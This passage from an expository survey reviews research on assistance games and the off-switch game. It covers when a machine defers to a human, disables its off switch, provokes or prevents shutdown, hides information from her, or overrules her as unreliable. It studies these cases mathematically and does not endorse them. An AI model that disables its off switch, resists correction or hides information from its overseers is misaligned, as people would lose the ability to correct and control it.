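They didn't apply the method to our buttons, but it is easy to do. A level-0 human ignores the machine. Neither button directly lowers her reward, so she has no reason to prefer one, and we can assume she presses at random. A press then gives the level-1 machine no information, so the machine ignores it. The level-2 human knows that the machine is ignoring her, so she may as well press at random too, and the same reasoning repeats at every higher level without producing a code.

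Now suppose that the level-0 human presses left 60% of the time when she wants tea and right 60% of the time when she wants coffee. The level-1 machine reads left as tea and right as coffee, and is correct 60% of the time. The level-2 human knows how the machine reads her, so she always presses left for tea and right for coffee, which brings the payoff to 1. If the original habit had been the reverse, the same reasoning would have produced the opposite convention. Reasoning through the levels turns a weak habit into a perfect convention, but the habit still has to come from outside the model.

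Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi see this kind of starting point as an advantage. They object to equilibrium analysis because there may be several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and because an equilibrium doesn't specify what a player should do if the other departs from it. A player who starts from definite beliefs about the other always has a best action. But a player who reasons to level $l$ may fail to predict one who reasons further. No finite level removes this problem, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the general impossibility of perfect mutual modelling to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

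Computation is a further obstacle. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, say that nested beliefs make the usual difficulties of POMDPs even worse. Their approximate method samples possible beliefs at every level of nesting, which makes beliefs easier to track but does not reduce the large number of possible policies.

Interactive POMDPs support the critic's claim that assistance games are not new, since more than a decade before CIRL they could already model a human who reasons about the machine. They give less support to the claim that a plain POMDP is enough. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi developed them because a plain POMDP treats other agents as part of the environment, usually a static one, and so leaves a player's beliefs about those agents out of the solution.

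### Pedagogic equilibrium

Fisac and colleagues avoid the regress differently. They look for a rule for the human's actions and a way for the robot to interpret them that are consistent with each other, rather than starting from a level-0 human. They call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The human is pedagogic because she considers what the robot will learn from her actions. The robot is pragmatic because it interprets her actions on the assumption that she does this.

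They let $Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ stand for how well the team can expect to do from state $s$ if the robot's belief is $b$, the players take actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and the human's goal is $\theta$. People make mistakes, so she chooses better actions with higher probability but not with certainty:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big).$$

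A high $\beta$ means that she nearly always picks the best action, and a $\beta$ near zero means that she picks almost at random. The robot uses this rule to update its belief:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

The two formulas depend on each other. How good an action is for her depends on what the robot will believe after seeing it, and what the robot will believe depends on how good the action would have been for each possible goal. An equilibrium solves both formulas at once. Fisac and colleagues compute it backwards from the last step of the game, much as a planner would solve a POMDP. They point out that, unlike in a POMDP, the belief update depends on the value function.

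In one of their examples, a human wants soup, but the robot starts out thinking she probably wants salad. She waits for a turn instead of chopping spinach, which salad needs and soup doesn't. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew her goal doesn't work out that she wants soup, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot that sees exactly the same actions reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup.

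They also computed how often the pair would cook the right dish when there are four possible recipes and the robot has no initial idea which one she wants:

| Human's rationality | Robot and human in equilibrium | Standard IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Low ($\beta = 1$) | 29% | 24% |
| Medium ($\beta = 2.5$) | 70% | 38% |
| High ($\beta = 5$) | 97% | 46% |
| Perfect | 100% | 71% |

The critic is right that, once the equilibrium is known, the human's half of it can be written into a single-agent POMDP, and the robot's half will be an optimal policy. But finding the human's half took a two-player calculation. The single-agent approach that treats the human as an expert who disregards the robot's inferences gives the results in the right-hand column. The numbers come from simulated humans who follow the formula. Fisac and colleagues cite psychological research in which people teach and learn in roughly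 this way, but they also assume that a person can tell what the robot currently believes, and they did not test their robot with real people on the cooking task.

A game can also have more than one equilibrium, as their own example of the blue and red buttons shows. Hadfield-Menell proves that, for any CIRL game with a rational human, a modified POMDP algorithm finds the machine's half of an optimal pedagogic equilibrium. The buttons game has two such equilibria, so the machine may play its half of one while the human plays the other.

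Perhaps the players could find a common equilibrium by learning. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved a theorem in 2016 about agents that learn to predict one another, which gives a partial answer for a general form of CIRL where neither player directly observes what the other sees or does. The theorem assumes that the robot uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from its belief and acting for a while as if it were true, and that its possible reward functions include the human's real one. It also assumes that the human's behaviour becomes optimal in the long run and meets a technical condition on how computable it is. Finally, she must be able to teach the robot, in the sense that if its estimate of how well it is serving her keeps being wrong, she loses by not correcting it. Under these assumptions, for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that both players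 are within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply to each other tends to 1.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about teaching. Without it, the robot may settle on a best reply based on false beliefs about the world and continue to serve the human badly. Even with it, the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium, which could be the poor one in which the human always presses left and the machine always makes tea. A single-agent theorem covers the robot's learning, since it can treat the human as part of an unknown environment, but showing that both players end up near an equilibrium requires a model that includes both as players.

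### Helping someone who is still learning

CIRL assumes that the human knows what she wants. Hadfield-Menell gives an example in which she doesn't. Every morning a person drinks either coffee or tea. One is worth 1 to her and the other 0, but she has tried neither, and making a drink herself takes effort worth 0.1. Left alone, she soon finds out which she likes and gets 0.9 a day. A robot that assumes she already knows which she likes will watch what she makes on the first morning and serve her that drink every day afterwards. Since her first choice is a guess, she averages 0.5 a day, which is worse than having no robot. The robot should instead make her a drink on the first day so that she can find out what she likes, let her make her own on the second so that it can find out too, and make her drinks from the third day on, when she gets 1 a day.

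*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a general model. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. The player has to find the best arm while losing as little as possible on the others. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the human sees the payout. Regret is the total shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm.

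They prove that if an expert, who already knows the payouts, suggests the best arm more often than any other, a robot that pulls her most frequent suggestion has finite expected regret, however long the game lasts. In an ordinary bandit, regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The robot can also help a learner who usually suggests the arm with the best average so far. It follows her most frequent suggestion but occasionally tries each arm, less and less often, so that she keeps learning, and its average regret per round falls to zero. But if the robot treats a greedy learner as an expert, the pair can get stuck on a bad arm permanently.

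How well a human learns alone is a poor guide to how good a partner she will be for the robot. One example is a human who follows a crude rule called win-stay-lose-shift. When an arm pays out she suggests it again, and when it doesn't she suggests another at random. Alone she does badly, because she leaves even a good arm whenever it fails to pay out. But if every payout is either 1 or 0, the robot can infer from her next suggestion exactly what the last pull paid. It can then use the best known bandit strategy as if it saw the payouts itself, and the pair matches the optimal regret. Chan and colleagues also prove that the pair cannot do well unless her suggestions contain enough information about which arm is best.

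Their simulations had four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to assist various simulated humans, and then tried it with humans other than the one it had trained with. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help:

| How the human really learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
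| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal strategy (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the human did worse with a robot that had the wrong model than with no robot. This could happen even when the robot's model treated the human as learning. A robot trained to help the near-optimal learner left the win-stay-lose-shift human 2.21 worse off. These humans are all textbook strategies rather than real people, whose ways of learning may be harder to model. The small loss with the near-optimal learner, even under the right model, comes from imperfect training, since a robot that copied her would lose nothing.

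A single-agent model accounts for most of this. Chan and colleagues say that the best response to a given human strategy is the solution to a POMDP whose hidden state contains the payouts and whatever is in the human's head. Someone who had never heard of assistance games could therefore have proved each theorem about a particular kind of human. But to discover that a bad learner can be a better partner than a good one, a researcher has to solve one such POMDP for each kind of human and compare the solutions. She would do that only if she regarded the human's strategy as something that could be different.

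The bandit also shows how much harm a mismatched code can do. Suppose that the human uses her suggestions purely as signals, naming arm 1 after a payout and arm 0 after none, and that the robot reads them the wrong way round. If one arm pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, the robot will conclude the reverse. A robot that is better at finding the best arm will therefore settle on the worst one more reliably. Hadfield-Menell confirms that with mismatched codes the pair can do arbitrarily badly and may even minimise the human's utility, although her behaviour contains plenty of information about her goal.

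Mismatches did less damage in his cooking experiments, where the human's signals also have to help make the meal. With three ingredients and four recipes, he trained robots on several models of the human and then paired them with humans who behaved differently. The pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time if she acted pedagogically, even if she also made random mistakes. If she ignored the robot's beliefs, they succeeded about 70% of the time when she was otherwise rational and about 40% when she wasn't. A tomato is useful in soup however the robot interprets it, so fewer codes are plausible than when signals only communicate.

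A critic could fairly call this failure ordinary model misspecification, since any planner with a wrong model of its environment can fail. The two-player model adds a reason to expect the failure, which is that the designer and the human may have chosen different optimal solutions.

### When the machine should hide something

Emmons and colleagues (ICML 2025) show that in partially observable assistance games, an optimal machine must sometimes limit what the human observes. They also prove that under certain conditions it never needs to.

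In their definition, an action interferes with her observations if some other action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but would give her strictly more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by leaving things out or adding noise, without knowing anything else about the world, as they could produce a summary from a full report.

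Suppose a human wants to install a program that comes in ten versions. She can see a list of the available ones, but only the machine can see which will work with her other software. It can't send her a message, though it can remove versions from the list. The optimal machine removes the ones that won't work, and she installs any version she still sees. In a game like this, every optimal policy pair requires the machine to interfere with what she sees.

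Their main results depend on who knows what and who can talk:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The machine has no private information | Some optimal policy pair has no interfering actions |
| The machine has private information and no way to send it | In some games, every optimal pair has interfering actions |
| The machine can send the human unlimited messages | Some optimal pair has no interfering actions |
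| Any game, judging the machine's policy as a whole | Some optimal pair has no interference |
| The human won't give up immediate reward to send a signal | In some games, the machine can reach the optimum only by interfering |
| Both players can send unlimited messages | Some optimal pair has no interference, and the human can take what she sees at face value |
| The human makes random errors, more often when the options are close in value | In some games, the machine should interfere even if neither player has private information |

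The result about whole policies restores the old theorem that information never hurts. A human who knows the machine's policy can learn from the shortened list which versions work, which she could not have learned from the full list, even though shortening the list removes information when we consider that action alone. Knowing the policy also means she can always form accurate probabilities about the world, even while the machine interferes, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception".

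Game theory had already covered part of this. The paper cites Bassan and colleagues (2003), who showed that extra information cannot hurt in a class of games that includes those with a common payoff. Their result is for players who act once and at the same time. The new results are about players whose actions change what the other sees, so hiding something can become a way of communicating.

Whether one needs a second player to see all this varies from result to result. The case of random errors needs only one. Suppose that a human has to choose between two settings for a computer command, and the machine can show her a long manual or a short summary. After reading the summary, she knows which setting is better and expects it to be worth 4, against 0 for the other. After reading the manual, she knows the exact difference, which is equally likely to be 1 or 7. With $\beta = 1$, her expected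 payoff is

$$\frac{4}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 3.93 \quad\text{with the summary, and}\quad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + \frac{7}{1+e^{-7}}\right) \approx 3.86 \quad\text{with the manual.}$$

The manual makes her more careless when little is at stake, and this outweighs the extra care she takes when there is more to lose. The machine should show her the summary, and it can work this out from a fixed rule for how she chooses. (Oddly, a more error-prone human would do better with the manual. The summary is better only if $\beta$ is above about 0.77.)

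The list of software versions is less clear-cut. If a designer fixes the human as someone who installs any version she sees, removing the bad ones is already the machine's optimal policy in a single-agent POMDP. But the theorem is stronger, because it rules out every other way she might have behaved. Proving it requires varying her policy along with the machine's. A Dec-POMDP allows this, so a critic who starts from Dec-POMDPs can claim the result, but one who starts from the machine's own POMDP can't.

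Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The human saw the first number for every product. The machine saw some of the second numbers and could hide products from her. When it saw none, every product it hid lowered the expected payoff, in line with their theorem. The more it saw, the more it gained by hiding products, but hiding too many left too much of her private information unused. The exception was when the human chose almost at random, in which case the machine did best to make the choice for her by hiding all but one product.

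Their example of a human who won't signal leads back to the two buttons. The human is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about who made the ordinary ones. The machine will later have to choose a computer for her, so it needs to know her stronger preference. But today both computers on offer have ordinary processors, so if she just picks her favourite, the machine will learn only about the manufacturer. It can learn her stronger preference by making one computer look as if it's built around graphics processors and seeing which she picks.

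The machine could also leave her screen alone if the two of them had a code in which choosing the first computer meant "I prefer graphics processors" and choosing the second meant the opposite. Emmons and colleagues think it implausible that a person would override her own preference between the computers in front of her to follow such a code. An optimal policy pair can use either the trick or the code, but the machine will misread her choice if it uses the trick when she is signalling or relies on the code when she isn't. Its designer therefore has to know whether she will signal, and he can't learn that by solving the game.

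## Whether the off-switch result says more than the value of information

In the off-switch game, the human and the machine cannot fail by using different codes. The human makes only one decision, and she makes it last. She knows what each option is worth to her, so her best choice doesn't depend on what the machine expects of her, and the only open question is whether the machine will let her choose.

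A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine that is unsure what the human wants can have a reason to leave the switch working. They call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the old theorem that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff. A critic can accept that comparison and treat the result as a corollary of the theorem.

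### Three moves and one incentive

The machine is considering an action $a$, such as booking a hotel room, that is worth $U_a$ to the human. She knows this number, but the machine has only a belief about it. The machine moves first and has three options:

- $a$: act at once and bypass her. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- $w(a)$: propose the action and wait for her answer.
- $s$: switch itself off, which is worth 0.

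If the machine waits, she either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Machine's move | She chooses "off" | She chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, $w(a)$ | $0$ | $U_a$ |
| Act, $a$ | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Switch itself off, $s$ | $0$ | $0$ |

Let $\pi^H(U_a)$ be the probability that she lets the machine go ahead when the action is worth $U_a$. The machine's incentive to defer is

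$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}.$$

The first term is what the machine expects from waiting, and the second is the most it can expect without her. If $\Delta$ is negative, the machine does better to act at once or to switch itself off, depending on whether $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$ is positive or negative. The same quantity can be written as

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[-U_a(1-\pi^H(U_a))],\;\; \mathbb{E}[U_a\,\pi^H(U_a)]\big\}.$$

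The left-hand expression compares waiting with acting. These differ only when she refuses, so the expression measures the harm her refusals prevent, minus any benefit they prevent. The right-hand expression compares waiting with switching off, and these differ only when she approves.

Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper is about a rational human, who lets the machine go ahead exactly when $U_a$ is at least 0. Waiting then yields $U_a$ if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, so its payoff is $\max(U_a, 0)$. This is never less than $U_a$ and never less than 0, so $\Delta$ cannot be negative. If the machine thinks that the action might be good and might be bad, waiting is strictly better than either alternative:

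$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a>0]\,P(U_a>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a<0]\,P(U_a<0)\big\} > 0.$$

Suppose the action is worth $+10$ with probability 0.8 and $-20$ with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of $8 - 4 = 4$. If the machine waits, she approves the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 8. The incentive to wait is 4, the expected harm she prevents. A machine that was 99% sure the action was good would still gain by waiting, but only by 0.2.

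Corollary 1 covers a machine that is certain of $U_a$. Such a machine can already identify the right choice, so the human can do no better than agree with it. If she might choose wrongly, waiting for her is worse than making that choice at once. A machine without uncertainty therefore defers only to a human who makes no mistakes, and it gains nothing by deferring even then.

### The theorem about free evidence

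The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of the older theorem in 1967. A decision-maker has to choose from a set of acts $\mathcal{S}$, and before choosing she can learn, at no expense, which of several possibilities $E$ is true. She maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Then

$$\sum_E P(E)\, \max_{f \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}[f].$$

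The right side is the value of choosing now, and the left side is the value of learning $E$ first. The left side is at least as large because the act that looks best now will still be available after she learns $E$. If she took that act whatever she learned, the two sides would be equal, and choosing the best act for each $E$ can't do worse.

Others saw this before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to a neglected 1931 argument by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. In 1951, David Blackwell extended the idea to comparing sources of information. He showed that one source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when the second is a noisier copy of the first.

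Theorem 1 follows from Good's theorem in two lines. The machine's acts are $a$ and $s$, and it learns from the human's answer whether $U_a$ is negative. Knowing her answer, the machine would choose $a$ if she approved and $s$ if she refused, so letting her decide has the same result as learning her answer and then deciding.

Theorem 1 follows from a dominance argument, which is more elementary than the value-of-information argument behind Good's theorem. With a perfect human, waiting is at least as good as either alternative for every possible value of $U_a$, so the machine doesn't have to average over those values.

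### When the human makes mistakes

The analogy is less exact for a human who can be wrong. Suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.8(1-e)(10) + 0.2\,e\,(-20) = 8 - 12e.$$

This is more than the 4 from acting at once only while $e$ is below $1/3$.

If a gauge with the same error rate replaces her, the machine sees a reading of "good" or "bad" and can then take any action. Following the gauge gains it $4 - 12e$ over acting at once, and ignoring the gauge gains nothing, so the gauge is worth the larger of 0 and $4 - 12e$ up to an error rate of $2/3$. Above that rate, the machine does best to treat "good" as "bad" and "bad" as "good", which gains it $12e - 8$.

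| Error rate $e$ | Value of waiting | Gain from deferring to the human | Gain from the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −8 | 4 |

The two columns of gains agree until $e$ reaches $1/3$ and differ after that. A gauge that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the machine can reverse its readings, but a human who is always wrong does great harm if she makes the decision. Deferring to her gives the machine information but also takes away its control, and Good's theorem covers only the value of the information.

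The columns separate at $1/3$ because that is where the machine would stop obeying a refusal if it had the choice. Going ahead despite a refusal gains $8e$ in expectation from the cases where she mistakenly refused a good action, and loses $4(1-e)$ from the cases where she correctly refused a bad one. The total, $12e-4$, is negative below $1/3$ and positive above it. The formula for $\Delta$ shows that, in general, the machine has an incentive to leave the decision to her only if, after hearing her choice, it would have followed that choice anyway. Deference is worth exactly as much as the information while that condition holds, and is a loss where it fails. This is the same trade-off as in the economists' delegation models, with the machine as the party that can hand over the decision.

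Theorem 2 puts a number on the trade-off for a machine whose belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For a normal variable $X$ and a smooth function $f$, a standard identity gives $\mathbb{E}[X f(X)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(X)]$. Putting $\pi^H$ in place of $f$ and subtracting the better of $\mu$ and 0 gives

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU_a}\right] - |\mu|\, P(C).$$

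Here $C$ is the event that she corrects the machine by overruling what it would have done alone. The last term is what her corrections would lose if they were random. The slope $d\pi^H/dU_a$ measures how much more likely she is to approve an action when it is worth a little more, which roughly indicates how sensible she is. Multiplying its average by the variance gives the benefit of her judgment, which is larger when the machine knows less.

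For a perfectly rational human, the formula reduces to the textbook value of perfect information in a choice between two options. If $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, waiting raises the expected payoff from 1 to about 1.40. If the machine is more certain, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the gain is only about 0.004, and a small chance of human error would eliminate it.

To model such errors, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use

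$$\pi^H(U_a;\beta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U_a/\beta}},$$

so that she errs mostly when little is at stake. (A high $\beta$ here means more error, the reverse of the convention in Fisac and colleagues' work.) When $\beta$ is large and $\sigma$ is small, the machine should not defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

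A designer can strengthen the machine's incentive to defer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian answer. The paper shows this with simulated customers whose tastes follow a normal distribution and who each give the machine a noisy estimate of their own utility. The loss from exaggerating the noise grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. A Bayesian would expect exaggeration to do harm, since decisions based on the wrong probabilities are usually worse.

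Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about normal beliefs and the particular error curve. They found that the machine's choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average worth $u^+$ when good and $u^-$ when bad, and the probabilities $r^+$ and $r^-$ that she chooses correctly in each case. Acting is better than waiting when

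$$p\,(1-r^+)\,u^+ \;>\; (1-p)\,r^-\,|u^-|,$$

that is, when her mistaken refusals lose more than her correct refusals save. (The printed corollary contains a slip, and this is the correct condition.) In the example, she can refuse up to half of all good actions before acting becomes better, provided that she stops every bad one. If she never refuses a good action, even occasional success at stopping bad ones makes waiting worthwhile.

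Wängberg and colleagues present their version as fully game-theoretic. They represent an error-prone human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, which makes the game sometimes one of pure conflict. But the five numbers all describe what the machine believes before it moves, and comparing its options takes only an expected-value calculation. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game further, leaving the machine uncertain about only two yes-or-no questions, whether the human prefers the action and whether she will choose rationally. If a good action is worth 1 and a bad one $-1$, the machine should defer when the human is more likely to be right than the machine is.

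### The human as part of the environment

"The Off-Switch Game" offers an argument against the charge that the game is an ordinary decision problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a machine has no incentive to defer to the human if it treats her as part of the environment. They replace her decision with a random event that lets the action through with fixed probability $p$. Waiting is then worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U_a]$, which cannot exceed the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$ and 0. In the example, if the human approves 80% of proposals without looking at them, waiting is worth 3.2, less than the 4 from acting.

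The calculation is right, but it assumes that her choice is independent of the action's value. That does not follow from her being part of the environment. A thermometer is also part of the environment, and its reading depends on the temperature, just as observations in a POMDP depend on the hidden state.

The game becomes a POMDP if the hidden state is "good" or "bad" and the machine has its usual three actions. Waiting leads to approval with probability $1-e$ in the good state and $e$ in the bad state, and the payoff follows. Solving this one-player problem gives $8-12e$ for waiting, as before, and the machine defers whenever $e$ is below $1/3$. In Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDP, the user's rule for acting already depended on her hidden goal.

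The paper's theorems also rely on the fixed-human reduction. The reduction is harmless here, because a human who knows $U_a$ and moves last gains nothing by anticipating the machine. So the POMDP critic has a better case against the off-switch game than against CIRL in general. The off-switch argument does establish a narrower point, that a machine has no reason to allow a shutdown it regards as an accident unrelated to how well it is doing.

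The off-switch result is still worth knowing, because reinforcement-learning researchers often ignored uncertainty about rewards. A machine that can learn nothing more about its reward function, such as a robot that has seen its last demonstration, loses nothing by acting on the average of the reward functions it considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch that a human controls gives the machine a way to learn more.

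### Indifference to the switch

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already tried to solve the shutdown problem without treating the switch as evidence. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down when someone presses its button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Their agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. The obvious design uses the programmers' normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and gives a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if somebody does.

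They prove that a reward that is too low makes the agent prevent the press, and that one that is too high makes it provoke the press. Suppose that the agent's normal work is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent could disable the button, which would reduce the value of its work to 9. It could also alarm the programmers, which would also reduce the value of its work to 9 and raise the probability of a press to 0.9. Its options are worth:

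| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $5 + 0.5c$ |
| Disable it | $9$ |
| Alarm the programmers | $0.9 + 0.9c$ |

The agent disables the button if $c$ is below 8 and alarms the programmers if $c$ is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues suggest setting $c$ to the best utility available when nobody presses the button, which is 10 here. The agent then leaves the button alone, because interfering with it would lose some utility and gain none.

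At $c=10$, however, the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. If disabling the button did not affect its work, doing so would also be worth 10, and the agent would have no reason not to do it. It also would not repair a broken button if the repair lowered its payoff. In the off-switch game with a perfect human, the machine in the worked example would lose 4 by disabling its switch, so it has a positive reason to keep the switch working.

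Indifference also has an advantage, because it doesn't depend on what the agent thinks of the person pressing the button. A deferential agent lets a toddler switch it off only if it thinks the toddler knows better than it does.

Good's theorem assumes that learning does not change the decision-maker's utilities, so it does not apply to Soares and colleagues' design, in which pressing the button changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the objective fixed and made the press informative about it, which turned the shutdown problem into one that Good's theorem could solve. The mathematics was old, but applying it here was a real change in approach. The change was not obvious, since Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about utility the year before and judged it unlikely to lead to a general understanding.

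They gave an example of how it could fail. Programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has plenty to learn, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging them. Corollary 1 helps explain why. If drugging people is better than shutting down under every possibility the agent considers, the agent can only see pressing the button as a mistake.

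### Machines that don't value the answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses the analogy with Good's theorem to examine what happens when the theorem's assumptions fail. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Some decision theories instead give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may turn down free evidence because it might be misleading. Agents with imprecise beliefs, who use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, can do the same. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to these agents under plausible decision rules.

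Good also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that an AI agent would be certain of this, because exact updating is computationally intractable and physical systems malfunction. An agent that assigns even a small probability to updating wrongly can have a reason to reject free information.

These are known limits of Good's theorem, and Neth's contribution is to apply them to the off-switch game. They weaken the analogy more than they weaken Theorem 1. If the human is perfect and her refusal takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the action is worth. A machine that worries about the worst case should therefore still wait, and so should one that doesn't trust its own updating, since it doesn't need to update. Neth notes that aversion to information matters when the machine hears the answer and then makes its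 own decision.

Neth's other objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian. A robot called Rob is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks that the booking is worth between $-10$ and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 40. With a perfectly reliable answer, asking is worth 40.5. Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, because the line is noisy or because she deceives herself about what she likes. Asking and obeying is then worth

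$$0.9(1-\epsilon)(45) - 0.1\,\epsilon\,(5) = 40.5 - 41\epsilon,$$

which is below 40 once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. Rob still values learning, in the sense that he would never pay to avoid hearing her answer. He just wouldn't do what she said. Neth concludes that deferring is not the same as learning, because deferring also changes the set of options.

The surer Rob is to begin with, the fewer mistakes Alice can make before asking her is no longer worthwhile. In an example that Neth takes from Russell, the hotel is worth between $-40$ and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. By the same calculation, asking remains better until Alice's error rate reaches about 31%.

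The off-switch paper had already shown that a confident machine should overrule an unreliable human, so the mathematics here isn't new. Neth's more damaging point is that when signals are misleading, whether the machine accepts correction depends on its prior belief about people's preferences, which Neth thinks is presumably as hard to specify as the reward function. But the game was meant to give designers machines that would accept correction even if nobody had specified the right reward function. Neth agrees that overruling a human who is probably wrong looks reasonable if the machine's prior is reasonable, but it looks very bad if the prior is strange and the machine is about to do something irreversible.

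The value of information can even give the machine a reason to disable its off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human is the only source of information about the objective. Suppose instead that the machine has a free and perfectly accurate gauge, and that the human errs 10% of the time. Deferring to her is worth 6.8, while disabling the switch, reading the gauge and then deciding is worth 8. Deference therefore depends both on whether the machine is properly uncertain and on whether it can get the same information elsewhere, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes.

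### Messages before the decision

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the human tell the machine something about her preferences before it decides whether to defer. In their example, she wants a good risotto and compares pairs of recipes that differ in the amount of butter. The machine uses her comparisons to estimate how much she would like any other recipe. It can then make a new recipe at once, stick to the one she knows, or ask her. Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues' irrational human, who minimises her own utility, is unrealistic. In their model, the human's judgments contain random noise, or she can't tell similar recipes apart.

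Their conclusions, stated as conditions on the machine's incentive, largely repeat the earlier ones:

| | The machine knows her utility | The machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She is rational | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always optimal |
| She makes noisy judgments | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the noise and on the machine's uncertainty |

If asking reduces the payoff at all, a machine that knows the human's utility never asks her, even if she is perfectly rational. Good's theorem would lead us to expect this, since it shows only that free evidence does no harm, and evidence that changes nothing isn't worth even a small loss. Benavoli and colleagues also argue that she has no incentive to lie. This is the case of Crawford and Sobel's model with no bias.

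Benavoli and colleagues also test actual learning algorithms. In each of 1,000 simulations, the machine received 30 noisy comparisons and then chose one of its three options. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred. Three others, which also tracked their uncertainty using different approximations, sometimes deferred, and their decisions were fairly similar. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that engineers should not build such systems on models without a measure of uncertainty, because the systems would risk disabling their own off switches. The simulation supports a weaker conclusion, because a machine that doesn't defer in it simply makes the risotto without asking, which is very different from tampering with a switch.

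### When the machine knows something she doesn't

In all of these versions, the human knows everything the machine knows about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) drops this assumption and gives each player private observations. Its results go further beyond the value of information than those of any other version.

In one example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the code it has written is legacy code or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

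| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | $+3$ | $-5$ |
| Version 2.0 | $-1$ | $+5$ |

If the machine always waits for the human's decision, she doesn't know whether the code is legacy or modern. She refuses to run version 1.0, because she expects a loss, and approves version 2.0. The expected payoff is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The pair does best if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which gives $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$. The machine then bypasses the human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

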